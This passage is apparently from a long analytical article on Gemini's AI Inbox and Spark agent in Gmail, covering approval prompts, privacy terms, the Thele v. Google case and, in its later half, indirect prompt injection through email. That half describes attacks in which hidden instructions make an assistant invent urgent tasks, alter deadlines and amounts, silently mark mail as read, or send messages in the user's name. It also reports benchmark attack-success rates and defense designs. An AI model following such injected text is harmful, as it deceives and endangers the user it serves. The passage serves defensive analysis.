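This holds only if she can spot an early mistake at the end and nothing irreversible happens before then. A draft request for Thursday at 8:30 looks fine unless she remembers that she has to take her daughter to school then. The final screen would have to show that Gemini checked only her work calendar and not the family one. If the first step of a task is to cancel the old appointment, Gemini needs her approval before that step, even if this means she has to approve twice.

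An undo function would reduce the need for approval, but only for some actions. It couldn't take back an email that the dentist has already read. To reverse something Spark has done, users have to follow a link to the relevant app and make the change themselves, which would take a long time for 500 labels.

### Whether people read what they approve

An approval step protects users only if they read what they approve, and there is good reason to doubt they will. At 86% accuracy, Maya would see about six correct drafts for every wrong one. If Gemini's accuracy improved to 97%, she would see more than 30 for every wrong one. After a month of approving good drafts, most people would start to skim.

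Their inattention could cancel out much of the improvement. If a user catches 80% of the 86% agent's errors, 2.9% of tasks still end badly. If a user trusts the 97% agent so much that they catch only 10% of its errors, 2.7% of tasks do. These catch rates are invented, but they show that a better model doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes reach other people.

The available evidence about real users is indirect, because Google hasn't published how often people change or reject what Gemini puts on a preview card. The 70% acceptance rate it reported for Help Me Write doesn't measure how carefully people read the text first. More worryingly, Lucca used an email assistant every day without noticing its wrong labels. People may well be more careful with a "Send" button, since those labels didn't require approval and a wrong label matters less than a wrong email. But Lucca knew more about the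 system's weaknesses than almost any ordinary user would.

On its help page, Google describes "active supervision" as the most important protection and asks users to review confirmation requests "closely". Woodward acknowledged in November that Google hadn't eliminated all mistakes. But much of the appeal of a 24/7 agent is that nobody has to watch it. Spark can keep working in a remote browser after the user has closed their computer. A person who has to supervise 15 tasks closely might save little time by delegating them.

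Approval steps are still useful. Even a user who catches one error in five is better off than one who is never asked, and an inattentive person would probably still notice a plan to delete 4,000 emails. But the limits of these steps are a reason to ask rarely, about actions that are hard to reverse, and to make the important details easy to see. For the dentist, that would mean putting the date, the time and any conflict in Maya's calendar above the text of the draft. Asking for permission to apply a label would mostly train her to click without reading. By this standard, Google is right to let Gemini log reminders without a preview. Its exception for bulk changes in Google Tasks is harder to defend, because deleting a long list of private tasks could be difficult to undo.

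Barnes's autopilot would go further by replacing many small approvals with a single one, given in advance for "emails like this". That avoids careless clicking, but its success depends on which emails count as alike. Maya might get a routine reminder about Thursday's dental cleaning and tell Gemini to confirm her dentist's appointments automatically. The office's next email also asks her to confirm an appointment, but it has been moved to Monday at 9:30, during her meeting. A rule based on the sender and the request would treat both emails the same and accept Monday for her, even though the change required her decision.

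## What Google does with the mail it analyses

To put the dentist's message on Maya's to-do list, Gemini has to process the text of her private mail. Public arguments often confuse this automated reading with Google training its models on the mail or people at Google looking at it. Google acknowledges the automated reading, but says that it doesn't train Gemini on the mail and that its employees don't read it. The company's current privacy notices mostly support both denials, with exceptions that the short versions omit.

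### The "private room"

Barnes told The New York Times in January, in an article which the Oman Observer reprinted, that "each Gmail user is living inside his or her own private room." Barnes said that Gemini receives a question in that room, along with some emails that could answer it, and that the data never leaves the room to train Gemini. In April, Barnes compared using Gemini to inviting an assistant who has already learned about the world into a private room with your inbox, according to eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail*.

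The comparison is right about one technical point. During training, a developer adjusts the numbers that store what a language model has learned. Those numbers don't change when Gemini later reads Maya's electricity bill, so it can't repeat her bill to the next user. For that to happen, Google would have to collect her mail and train on it separately, which it says it doesn't do.

Gemini analyses mail on Google's servers, not on the user's computer. All the processing happens inside the company's own infrastructure, according to Google's privacy hub for Workspace customers, last updated in May 2026. At the January launch, Google told reporters that Gemini would handle Gmail requests in an isolated, secure architecture, according to BGR's *Google Unveils Ambitious Gmail Overhaul, And It's All About AI*. Google already stores the mail, so Gemini doesn't expose it to a new company. Google says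 that independent auditors check its practices against international standards, but it hasn't published enough about the isolation for outsiders to check it.

Barnes's comparison fits a search better than it fits AI Inbox. Google's *Here’s how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) says that Gemini "only processes what you ask for, then leaves your inbox." That fairly describes summarizing one long thread on request. With AI Inbox, nobody asks about a particular email, so Gemini has to keep returning to the inbox as new mail arrives, for as long as the feature is on.

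### What Google keeps

Google also wrote in April that Gemini in Gmail "does not retain your data". It is a little more careful in its notice for personal accounts, *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, which says that Gemini doesn't store a user's prompt or the output "without your permission".

Something has to store the output of AI Inbox, though, because the page shows when it last refreshed and Gmail has to record that Maya marked the electricity bill as done. Most likely Gmail saves the list in her account, and the model that wrote it keeps nothing. Google hasn't said how long it keeps old to-dos or whether deleting an email also deletes the text Gemini wrote from it. If Maya deletes a message from a clinic, AI Inbox should stop showing "Call the clinic about your biopsy", but she won't know whether Google still has a copy of the line.

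The rules differ for Workspace accounts, where administrators decide how long Google keeps users' prompts and Gemini's responses, from 90 days to indefinitely. Users can delete their own conversations unless an administrator prevents it. Google evidently wrote these rules for Gemini's side panel, where people type questions, and doesn't list AI Inbox separately. Since Google keeps these conversations, "does not retain your data" can't be true of every way of using Gemini in Gmail. When Gemini's text ends up in an email, Google keeps it under the same rules as the rest of the organization's mail.

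### Whether Gmail trains Gemini

For personal accounts, Google promises not to use Workspace content, which includes Gmail, to "train or improve Gemini or other generative AI models". It also says it doesn't use this content for advertising. For Workspace customers, the contract bars Google from training or fine-tuning the models behind Workspace's AI features on their data without the customer's prior permission. The customer is the organization, so an employer could give that permission for mail its employees wrote.

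People with personal accounts can lose this protection by connecting Gmail to other Google services. Personal Intelligence, an optional feature, lets the Gemini app and Google Search draw on a person's mail and photos. The terms of those services then apply to the shared data, and Google may use it to train models. The same applies if someone shares a screenshot of an email with the Gemini app. Spark, an optional agent, is also part of the Gemini app, so Gmail's promise may not cover what it reads.

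According to Google's help page on smart features, Google may use a person's data to improve these features while they are on, and the "learnings" may persist after the person turns them off or deletes the data. This doesn't contradict Google's promise not to train Gemini on people's email, because many of Gmail's automated features, such as its spam filter, aren't large language models. Google could, for example, use people's clicks to improve the ranking of senders without training Gemini on any email. Priority Inbox learned from clicks in much this way.

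### When people can see the mail

Google told the Times that nobody at the company looks at users' content, including the questions they ask Gemini about their mail. For Workspace, it has also promised in writing that people won't review an organization's content without permission. Its notice on Gemini in Gmail for personal accounts doesn't mention human review, so consumers have less to rely on.

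The clearest exception is Workspace Experiments, the early-access program for personal accounts. Under Google's terms for the program, updated in August 2026, human reviewers may read and annotate participants' data. This can include emails that Google's software selected automatically, as well as text the participant typed. Google says it aggregates or pseudonymizes automatically selected material before reviewers see it, unless the participant supplied it as feedback. It keeps the data for 18 months and may keep human-reviewed copies for up to four years.

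These terms apply only to people who join the program. Google hasn't said whether they covered the trusted testers who tried AI Inbox in January. If they did, those testers had much weaker privacy than later subscribers.

Feedback can also expose mail to people. Suppose Maya gives a thumbs-down to "Bring oranges on Saturday", a task meant for another parent. Google doesn't explain on its AI Inbox help page what Gmail sends with her rating. In its general notice for personal accounts, Google says it anonymizes or aggregates interactions such as spam reports and may use them to improve Workspace features. It's reasonable to guess that Google treats ratings the same way, but it doesn't include them in its examples.

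Google's feedback rules are more detailed for Workspace accounts. Users can add a reason and a comment to a rating, and Google receives the prompt and Gemini's output only if they tick a box to share them. Google may keep the feedback for up to 18 months and use it to fix bugs, spot trends and improve its AI products, but not to train the models behind Workspace's AI features. AI Inbox users never type a prompt, so it is unclear what ticking the box would share. If Maya had a Workspace account and ticked it, she might be sharing only the line about oranges, or the coach's whole email as well.

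A colleague in IT may be the person most likely to see how someone uses Gemini on a work account. Google gives administrators audit logs of users' interactions with Gemini, including those in Gmail. It doesn't say whether these logs include the to-dos in AI Inbox.

### Which terms apply to AI Inbox

According to the June version of Google's help page for AI Inbox, the Google Cloud Terms of Service cover the feature, and "the specific terms for pre-release features do not apply". This is reassuring for a business, because companies usually offer weaker guarantees for products in beta.

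The sentence is confusing for consumers because the Cloud terms are mainly for organizations, while most people who could use AI Inbox in June were subscribers with personal accounts. On its smart features page, Google refers personal users to its ordinary Privacy Policy and work or school users to the Google Cloud Privacy Notice. The help page makes no such distinction. Google probably wrote the sentence with Workspace customers in mind, and consumers would be taking a risk if they assumed it gave them the contractual protection against training that business customers have.

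### Turning it off

Gmail has three separate smart features settings. Google's guide for Workspace administrators lists some of what people lose by turning each of them off.

| Setting | What stops working |
|---|---|
| Smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Sorting into Primary, Social and Promotions; suggested text and quick replies; cards that summarize trips and deliveries |
| Smart features in Google Workspace | Gemini's summaries, drafts and answers; flights from Gmail in Calendar; personalized search in Drive |
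| Smart features in other Google products | For personal accounts: restaurant bookings in Maps, tickets in Wallet and Personal Intelligence |

AI Inbox probably needs the first two of these, because it uses both the Primary tab and Gemini. Someone who wants to keep Gemini away from their mail should therefore be able to turn off "Smart features in Google Workspace" and keep the sorting tabs. They would also lose the automatic calendar entries for flights, even though those don't need a chatbot. A user who unchecks only the Gmail, Chat and Meet box may lose the tabs but keep some Gemini features.

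People who dislike AI Inbox can hide it and keep everything else. Google describes this only as hiding the view, and hasn't said whether the analysis stops or Gemini keeps preparing a list that nobody sees. Continuing would waste computing power, but because it's possible, users who object to the analysis itself are better off using the smart features settings.

Smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and on by default everywhere else. AI Inbox's users are all in the United States, so they start with the settings on. A person with a personal account has to buy a plan to get AI Inbox, but someone whose employer uses Workspace may get it without having chosen anything.

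In Europe, Google relies on the user's consent to provide smart features. Once a user has turned one on, Google relies on its "legitimate interests" to use their content to improve that feature. This is a separate legal basis under European data protection law, and it doesn't require Google to ask for consent again.

Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, reported finding smart features on in one account, although Google says they are off by default in Europe. One account isn't strong evidence that Google ignores its own rule, especially since an older choice could have carried over, but it's a good reason to check the settings.

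### What an employer can change

In November, Google gave all adult Workspace users thread summaries and a basic drafting tool, which are on by default. Administrators can disable Gemini features in Gmail for their whole organization, but AI Inbox has no separate control, so an employer who doesn't want it presumably has to give up the summaries and drafting tools too.

Administrators can also choose whether smart features are on or off by default for their users. Any employee can override that choice, so a hospital that wants to keep Gemini out of its mail can't rely on this setting.

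In April, Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) announced more precise controls for administrators. Workspace Intelligence finds material for Gemini in Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, and administrators can turn off each source separately. A law firm could, for instance, let Gemini search its calendars but not its documents. All the sources are on by default, and a change can take up to 48 hours to take effect, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026).

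Turning off a source stops Gemini from searching it in the background, but Gemini can still use a file if an employee adds it to a prompt. Google warns that turning off sources may limit AI Overviews in Gmail. It doesn't say how this would affect AI Inbox, which also has to find relevant mail without being asked.

The strongest protection is client-side encryption, with which an organization encrypts its content so that Google has no technical means of reading it. This protection doesn't depend on Google keeping a promise, but it also means Gemini can't help with that mail.

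### The critics and *Thele v. Google*

In November 2025, social media posts warned Gmail users that Google had automatically opted them in to AI training on their messages. IBTimes UK's *Google's Gemini AI Enters Gmail* reports that Google spokesperson Jenny Thomson disputed these claims, and BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* called them misleading. Google's denial about training is more convincing than the posts, because its published terms support the denial and the posts offered no evidence.

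But Google's denial that it trains Gemini on Gmail doesn't address objections to Gemini reading the mail. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* accepts the denial but doubts that having Gemini scan an inbox for personalized insights is any better. Google says that the processing is isolated and that users stay in control. The isolation is hard for outsiders to verify. Users do have control, but in the United States they have to find a setting and turn it off.

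This is also the main complaint in *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action that two Google users brought in federal court in California in November 2025. They allege that Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini's smart features, then switched them on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts on or around 10 October 2025, according to the National Law Review. In the complaint, according to Insurance Journal (2025), they accuse Google of having Gemini go through and make use of every private message saved in people's accounts, along with the attachments. Their central claim is under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against wiretapping or recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved.

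Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC* reported that Google denied wrongdoing and in January asked the court to dismiss the case. Google argued that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that it accessed their data or that they were harmed. Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July. According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), Wise found that the plaintiffs had described only in general terms what Gemini could reach in their accounts, and had seen no sign of Gemini using their data, such as targeted advertisements or personalized suggestions.

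The ruling was about standing, the requirement that people who sue in federal court show a concrete injury of their own. It didn't settle whether switching Gemini on by default breaks California law. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies in privacy cases, concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did with their data, not what it could do. Wise also refused to consider an order against Google's future conduct, partly because the plaintiffs could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature".

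Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint, and MLex's *Gmail users filed amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported one on 18 August. In it, the plaintiffs accuse Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in. As of early December, the court appears not to have ruled on it.

AI Inbox would make part of the plaintiffs' task easier, because a to-do that links to its source email is good evidence that Gemini processed that message. Wise found that kind of detail missing. But a subscriber who paid for AI Inbox would struggle to argue that Google analysed their mail without consent. The people who sent the emails have a better argument about consent, though they don't see the to-dos that would show Gemini processed their messages.

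### People who write to Gmail users

When Priya emails Maya to ask for the photos from their hike, Gemini may process the email to write Maya's to-do. Google's smart features settings cover the account holder's own content and activity, and Maya's copy of the email is in Maya's account. If Priya also uses Gmail, turning off every smart feature presumably affects only her own mailbox. Wise's remark about disabling the feature doesn't help Priya, because the
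relevant setting is in Maya's account.

This is arguably nothing new, since anyone who sends an email gives up control of the recipient's copy. Maya could show it to her husband or let a secretary handle it, and spam filters have scanned incoming mail for decades. A to-do about hiking photos does Priya no obvious harm if only Maya sees it.

The reply is weaker for more sensitive messages. If Priya had written about her divorce, she would have been trusting Maya's discretion. A spam filter doesn't need those details, but Gemini can summarize them, and Gmail can infer from them how close the two women are. Priya's protection also depends on Maya's later choices. If Maya turns on Personal Intelligence, Google may use mail she shares to train models, which could include Priya's words. If she joins Workspace Experiments, a human reviewer might read them, probably without Priya's name attached.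 Google doesn't describe asking or telling Priya at any step.

American courts have considered automated scanning of email before. Robertson's *Angry email users can take Google to court for keyword scanning* reports that in 2013 Judge Lucy Koh allowed a group of email users to pursue a wiretapping case over Gmail's keyword scanning, without finding that Google had broken the law. *Thele* could raise the question again, since the California law requires consent from all parties to a confidential communication. The plaintiffs, however, are Gmail users complaining about their own accounts.

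For now, Priya can't opt out of Maya's AI Inbox. She could phone Maya instead, or encrypt her message so that Google can't read it. Few people encrypt a note to a friend.

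## Emails that carry instructions for the assistant

Anyone who knows Maya's address can send her an email, and Gemini may well read it. Priya only wanted her photos, but a dishonest sender can exploit how a language model reads text. The model receives an instruction such as "list what the recipient has to do" and the body of the email as one passage of text. Ordinary software can keep its commands separate from its data, but a language model has to work out from the meaning which sentences to follow, and it sometimes follows the sender's.

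Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call it indirect when the text comes from a third party rather than the user, and the American standards institute NIST also uses the term "agent hijacking". Wording alone often doesn't reveal an injection. The Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that a manager and an attacker might send exactly the same request for a project's revenue.

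AI Inbox makes this harder because it is designed to look for requests. When the property manager asks Maya to tell the office by 15 December whether she's renewing her lease, Gemini has to put that on her list. If it ignored every instruction in her mail, the list would be empty. Gemini therefore has to report the instructions meant for Maya and disregard any meant for itself.

### A false invoice doesn't need prompt injection

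Suppose a scammer sends Maya a fake electricity bill for $140, due on Friday. Gemini reads it correctly and writes "Pay the electricity bill of $140 by Friday". This is ordinary fraud, because the scammer was trying to fool Maya, and Gemini did what Google built it to do. Google distinguishes phishing from prompt injection in much the same way on a help page, where it describes phishing as using deceptive messages to steal people's personal information and prompt injection as trying to get an unintended or harmful response from an AI tool.

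The to-do Gemini writes from the fake bill may convince Maya more than the email itself would. In her ordinary inbox, she might notice a strange sender or clumsy wording. Gemini's rewriting removes the clumsy wording, and the bill appears in Gmail's own list beside her real dentist's appointment. Making Gemini better at resisting prompt injection wouldn't help, because the email contains no instruction for Gemini. A note that this sender has never billed her before would help more, but Google hasn't described one for AI Inbox.

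Attackers have begun to combine phishing with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign that the security company Barracuda analyzed. The email contained a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

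Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the AI to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. On a to-do list, that item could look just like one from an ordinary fraudulent email. But a user who opened the source email would see no such request, so the source link is a useful check.

Barracuda didn't say how common the campaign was. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells email security, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat, but victims may not know that an assistant misled them.

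### How the harm grows with the assistant's powers

The harm a successful injection can cause depends on what the assistant can do. Each row below adds to the harms in the rows above it.

| The assistant can | New harms | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| List and summarize | False tasks, altered amounts or dates, fake security warnings, missing messages | The user has to believe the list |
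| Draft replies | Private information or misleading text in a draft | The user has to send the draft |
| Send mail, or open and change other data | Messages in the user's name, deleted or hidden mail, information taken from other apps | Only the system's own limits and approval steps |

No published finding appears to concern AI Inbox itself. The closest is from July 2025, six months before Google announced the feature. Marco Figueroa, a researcher with Mozilla's bug bounty program for generative AI, showed that an email could turn Gemini's summaries in Gmail into a phishing tool, according to TechSpot. Few outsiders have had access to test AI Inbox, so the lack of findings isn't strong evidence that it is safe.

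Researchers have found the same weakness in other summarizers. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, reported that the security firm Permiso had made Microsoft Copilot's email summaries include phishing-style alerts. The security company Forcepoint ran an ordinary email and a manipulated one through a vulnerable summarizer ten times each. All ten summaries of the ordinary email gave its deadline of 21 August. All ten summaries of the manipulated email omitted that deadline and gave a date of 3 September and an amount of €46,200, neither of which appeared in the ordinary summaries. Forcepoint didn't test Gmail, so its results show how bad the harm can be without good defenses, not how likely it is in AI Inbox. If a summary changed Maya's lease deadline by that much, she could lose the apartment, even though no money or data would have left her account.

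Google added drafts to AI Inbox in May, which moved it into the table's second row. A good draft often needs facts from elsewhere in the mailbox, so a stranger's email can influence which private facts the assistant looks up and includes. Maya can stop a draft that openly quotes her bank balance, but Bhatt and colleagues showed that a draft can also disclose information in a form the user wouldn't recognize, so reading it carefully doesn't fully protect her.

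With an agent such as Gemini Spark, which can send messages and use other apps, the attacker may not need to deceive Maya. The agent could email a colleague from her address and ask them to approve something. The colleague has good reason to trust that address, and a system that ranks senders by past contact would probably rank the message highly.

An attacker can also use an agent to hide mail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant for urgent emails. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its answer and gives no hint that anything is wrong. If AI Inbox still treats a read email as a sign that the task is done, an agent that wrongly marks a message as read might also clear the reminder.

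Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that malicious notifications on Android phones could also make Gemini follow an attacker's instructions. Each app that Google connects to its assistant makes the assistant more useful, but may also expose it to text from strangers.

### Google's layers of defense

A malicious email has to get through several stages before an agent does any harm. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack into four: the agent retrieves the email, the email gets past the defenses, the model uses a tool, and the tool receives the details the attack needs. The paper argues that judging only whether a text looks malicious misses most of this process. Such a check could flag an alarming email that does no harm because the assistant never opens it, and miss a bland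 one that leads the assistant to send a file.

Google uses different defenses at different stages. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) starts with Gmail's filters, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, so fewer than one in 1,000 such messages would get through. But this rate covers all unwanted mail, much of it crude, and Google gives no separate figure for emails aimed at Gemini. AI Inbox also leaves out mail outside the Primary tab, which should exclude some of the emails that get past the filters.

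Next, classifiers trained on known attacks look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If they find any, Gemini can drop the affected material or refuse to answer, and Google says the user gets a warning. Google describes this for questions a user asks, but doesn't say whether a warning appears in AI Inbox, where Gemini writes the list without being asked a question. If a classifier wrongly flagged the property manager's email, the lease deadline could be missing from Maya's list without her knowing why.

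Google also trains Gemini to resist such instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, and Google uses such attacks as training examples. In an email scenario, the success rate of one kind of automated attack fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Both models are now old, but the drop shows that training can help, even though more than half of these attacks still succeeded.

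Another layer of defense marks the untrusted text. Google surrounds this text with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any hostile instructions inside. Other developers label each passage with its origin, so that the model can distinguish the user's words from a stranger's. These markings are easy to add, but the model can fail to follow a reminder, as it can any other instruction.

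Fixed rules don't have that problem, because ordinary software enforces them. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that controls which tools Gemini may use and how it may combine them. One such rule could stop Gemini from sending mail after it has read a message from a stranger. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model. Google's software also removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and blocks outside images, since both can carry private information out of an account.

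The last layer is the user's approval of risky actions. Attacks are harder for the user to catch than Gemini's own mistakes, because an attacker can try to make the request look routine.

Several imperfect layers can add up to a strong defense. If a filter missed 10% of attacks, the model obeyed 10%, and the two failures were unrelated, only 1% would succeed. But an attacker who keeps changing a message until it gets past both will succeed more often. Gavish writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google tests its defenses by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with each defense on and then off, but it hasn't published the success rates.

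### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

Filters and training make an attack less likely to work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes six general designs for keeping an agent safe even when an attack on the model succeeds. They follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper applies some of the designs to an assistant with access to a user's email and calendar.

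In the simplest version of that assistant, the user confirms every consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting actions that seem safe, such as emailing a coworker. An attacker could use that exemption to send the coworker a request in the user's name, even though no data would leave the company.

A stricter version, plan-then-execute, makes the assistant write down its steps before it opens any mail. If Maya asks it to send today's schedule to her husband, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to his address. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a step or another recipient, but it can still change what the email says. The plan can also be a short computer program, which allows more complicated tasks.

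The third version uses two language models: one plans the work and can use tools but has no access to the mail, and the other reads the mail but has no tools. The second model's answer is stored in a variable. The planning model can use that variable in an action but can't read its contents, so it can't follow any instructions they contain. Ordinary software inserts the contents when it carries out the action.

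| Design | What it protects | What can still go wrong | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | Actions the user can recognize as wrong | The user misses concealed information or approves without reading | Speed, especially when the user is speaking to a phone or watch |
| Plan-then-execute | The choice and order of actions | An email can influence the text of a message, or its recipients if the assistant looks them up | Tasks in which the mail decides the next step |
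| Two models | The model that has the tools | The contents of the envelope may be false or disclose private data | A planner that can react to what the mail says |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the second and third designs would barely limit an email assistant in most uses, because it shouldn't be taking new instructions from untrusted mail anyway. That's convincing when the user types a command, but less so for the "Start with Gemini" button that Google appears to be developing, because there the task itself comes from an email. An agent that had to settle its plan before reading the dentist's message couldn't learn from that message that Maya needed to reschedule. She would have to tell the agent herself, which would remove much of the convenience of a single button. Barnes's autopilot has the same problem.

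AI Inbox's list could use another of the six designs, though the paper doesn't apply it to email assistants. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software, or a second model that sees only those answers, then combines them. If Gemini read each of Maya's emails this way, a malicious message could falsify its own to-do but couldn't remove the lease from the list. However, Gemini would be worse at connecting emails. It would be less likely to notice that the dentist's schedule change replaces the earlier reminder, because no copy of the model would see both messages.

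### Access rules based on who takes part

The envelope in the two-model design can still carry Maya's private information to a stranger. Bhatt and colleagues address this by checking who will receive the information before the model sees it. An assistant may use a document only if everyone in the conversation already has permission to read it. With $P$ for the participants and $A(d)$ for the people allowed to read document $d$, the rule is

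$$d \text{ may be used} \iff P \subseteq A(d)$$

When Gemini drafts a reply to Priya, it could use her emails with Maya about the hike, but not Maya's bank statement. If Priya had copied in a friend, the friend would also need access to anything Gemini used. If any recipient lacks access to a document, an assistant that only drafts has to ask Maya for permission to use it, while one that sends mail by itself has to leave it out.

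The main argument for this rule is that it doesn't depend on spotting an attack. The manager and the attacker may ask for the project's revenue in identical words, but only the manager has permission to see the figure. Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters, output checks and isolation all leave an attacker some chance of success, whereas a permission check gives the same answer every time. Microsoft already uses a related rule in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's documents and restricts each model to people who may read every document it was trained on.

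The rule would be awkward in ordinary correspondence, because people write emails largely to tell others things they couldn't look up themselves. Maya's dentist can't see her calendar, so a drafting assistant would have to ask her before using it to suggest Thursday morning, and an automatic one couldn't use it at all. If Gemini asked each time, Maya would soon stop reading the requests. The rule suits a company better, because shared files there already have lists of permitted readers, though Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that those lists can contain mistakes. The rule also wouldn't prevent a false to-do, since Maya is the only reader and is allowed to see her own mail.

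### What the 2026 tests measured

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often real attacks work.

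Low rates per attempt can be misleading, because an attacker may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A separate Gray Swan benchmark measured a 4.7% success rate for one strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Independence is therefore a poor assumption over many attempts, probably because the model consistently resists some attacks. Repeated attempts still helped the attacker a great deal.

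Newer models do much better against old attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models. To test whether the problem was nearly solved, the Google DeepMind team created 100 artificial scenarios and had AI agents keep revising their attacks, with up to 320 attempts at each scenario.

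Against the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in 87% of the scenarios, and every attempt in 66%. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 34% and 10%, and the three downloadable models in the test resisted every attempt in 1%. When the attacker was the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all or nearly all of the scenarios. Better models are therefore better at both defending and attacking, which led Kurakin and colleagues to conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training alone.

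These figures don't measure the risk to a Gmail user. The team tested no part of Gmail, and they switched off the defenses that Google puts around its models. The attacker also received a score after every attempt, and most of the actions it tried to cause were harmless and unrelated to the user's request. A model might be less likely to take a plainly dangerous action. In a smaller test with Google's surrounding defenses on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 25 attempts at each. An older attack tool succeeded in 2.

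A failed attack can still spoil the assistant's work. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than most, at 8.4%, but the share of tasks it completed usefully fell from 75% to 53% when the material contained an attack. In AI Inbox, a failure of that kind might leave the user with a missing to-do and no sign of fraud.

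Among Google's cheaper models, attackers compromised Gemini 2.5 Flash in 23.2% of runs and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9%. The difference would matter for AI Inbox if Google runs it on one of its smaller models to save money.
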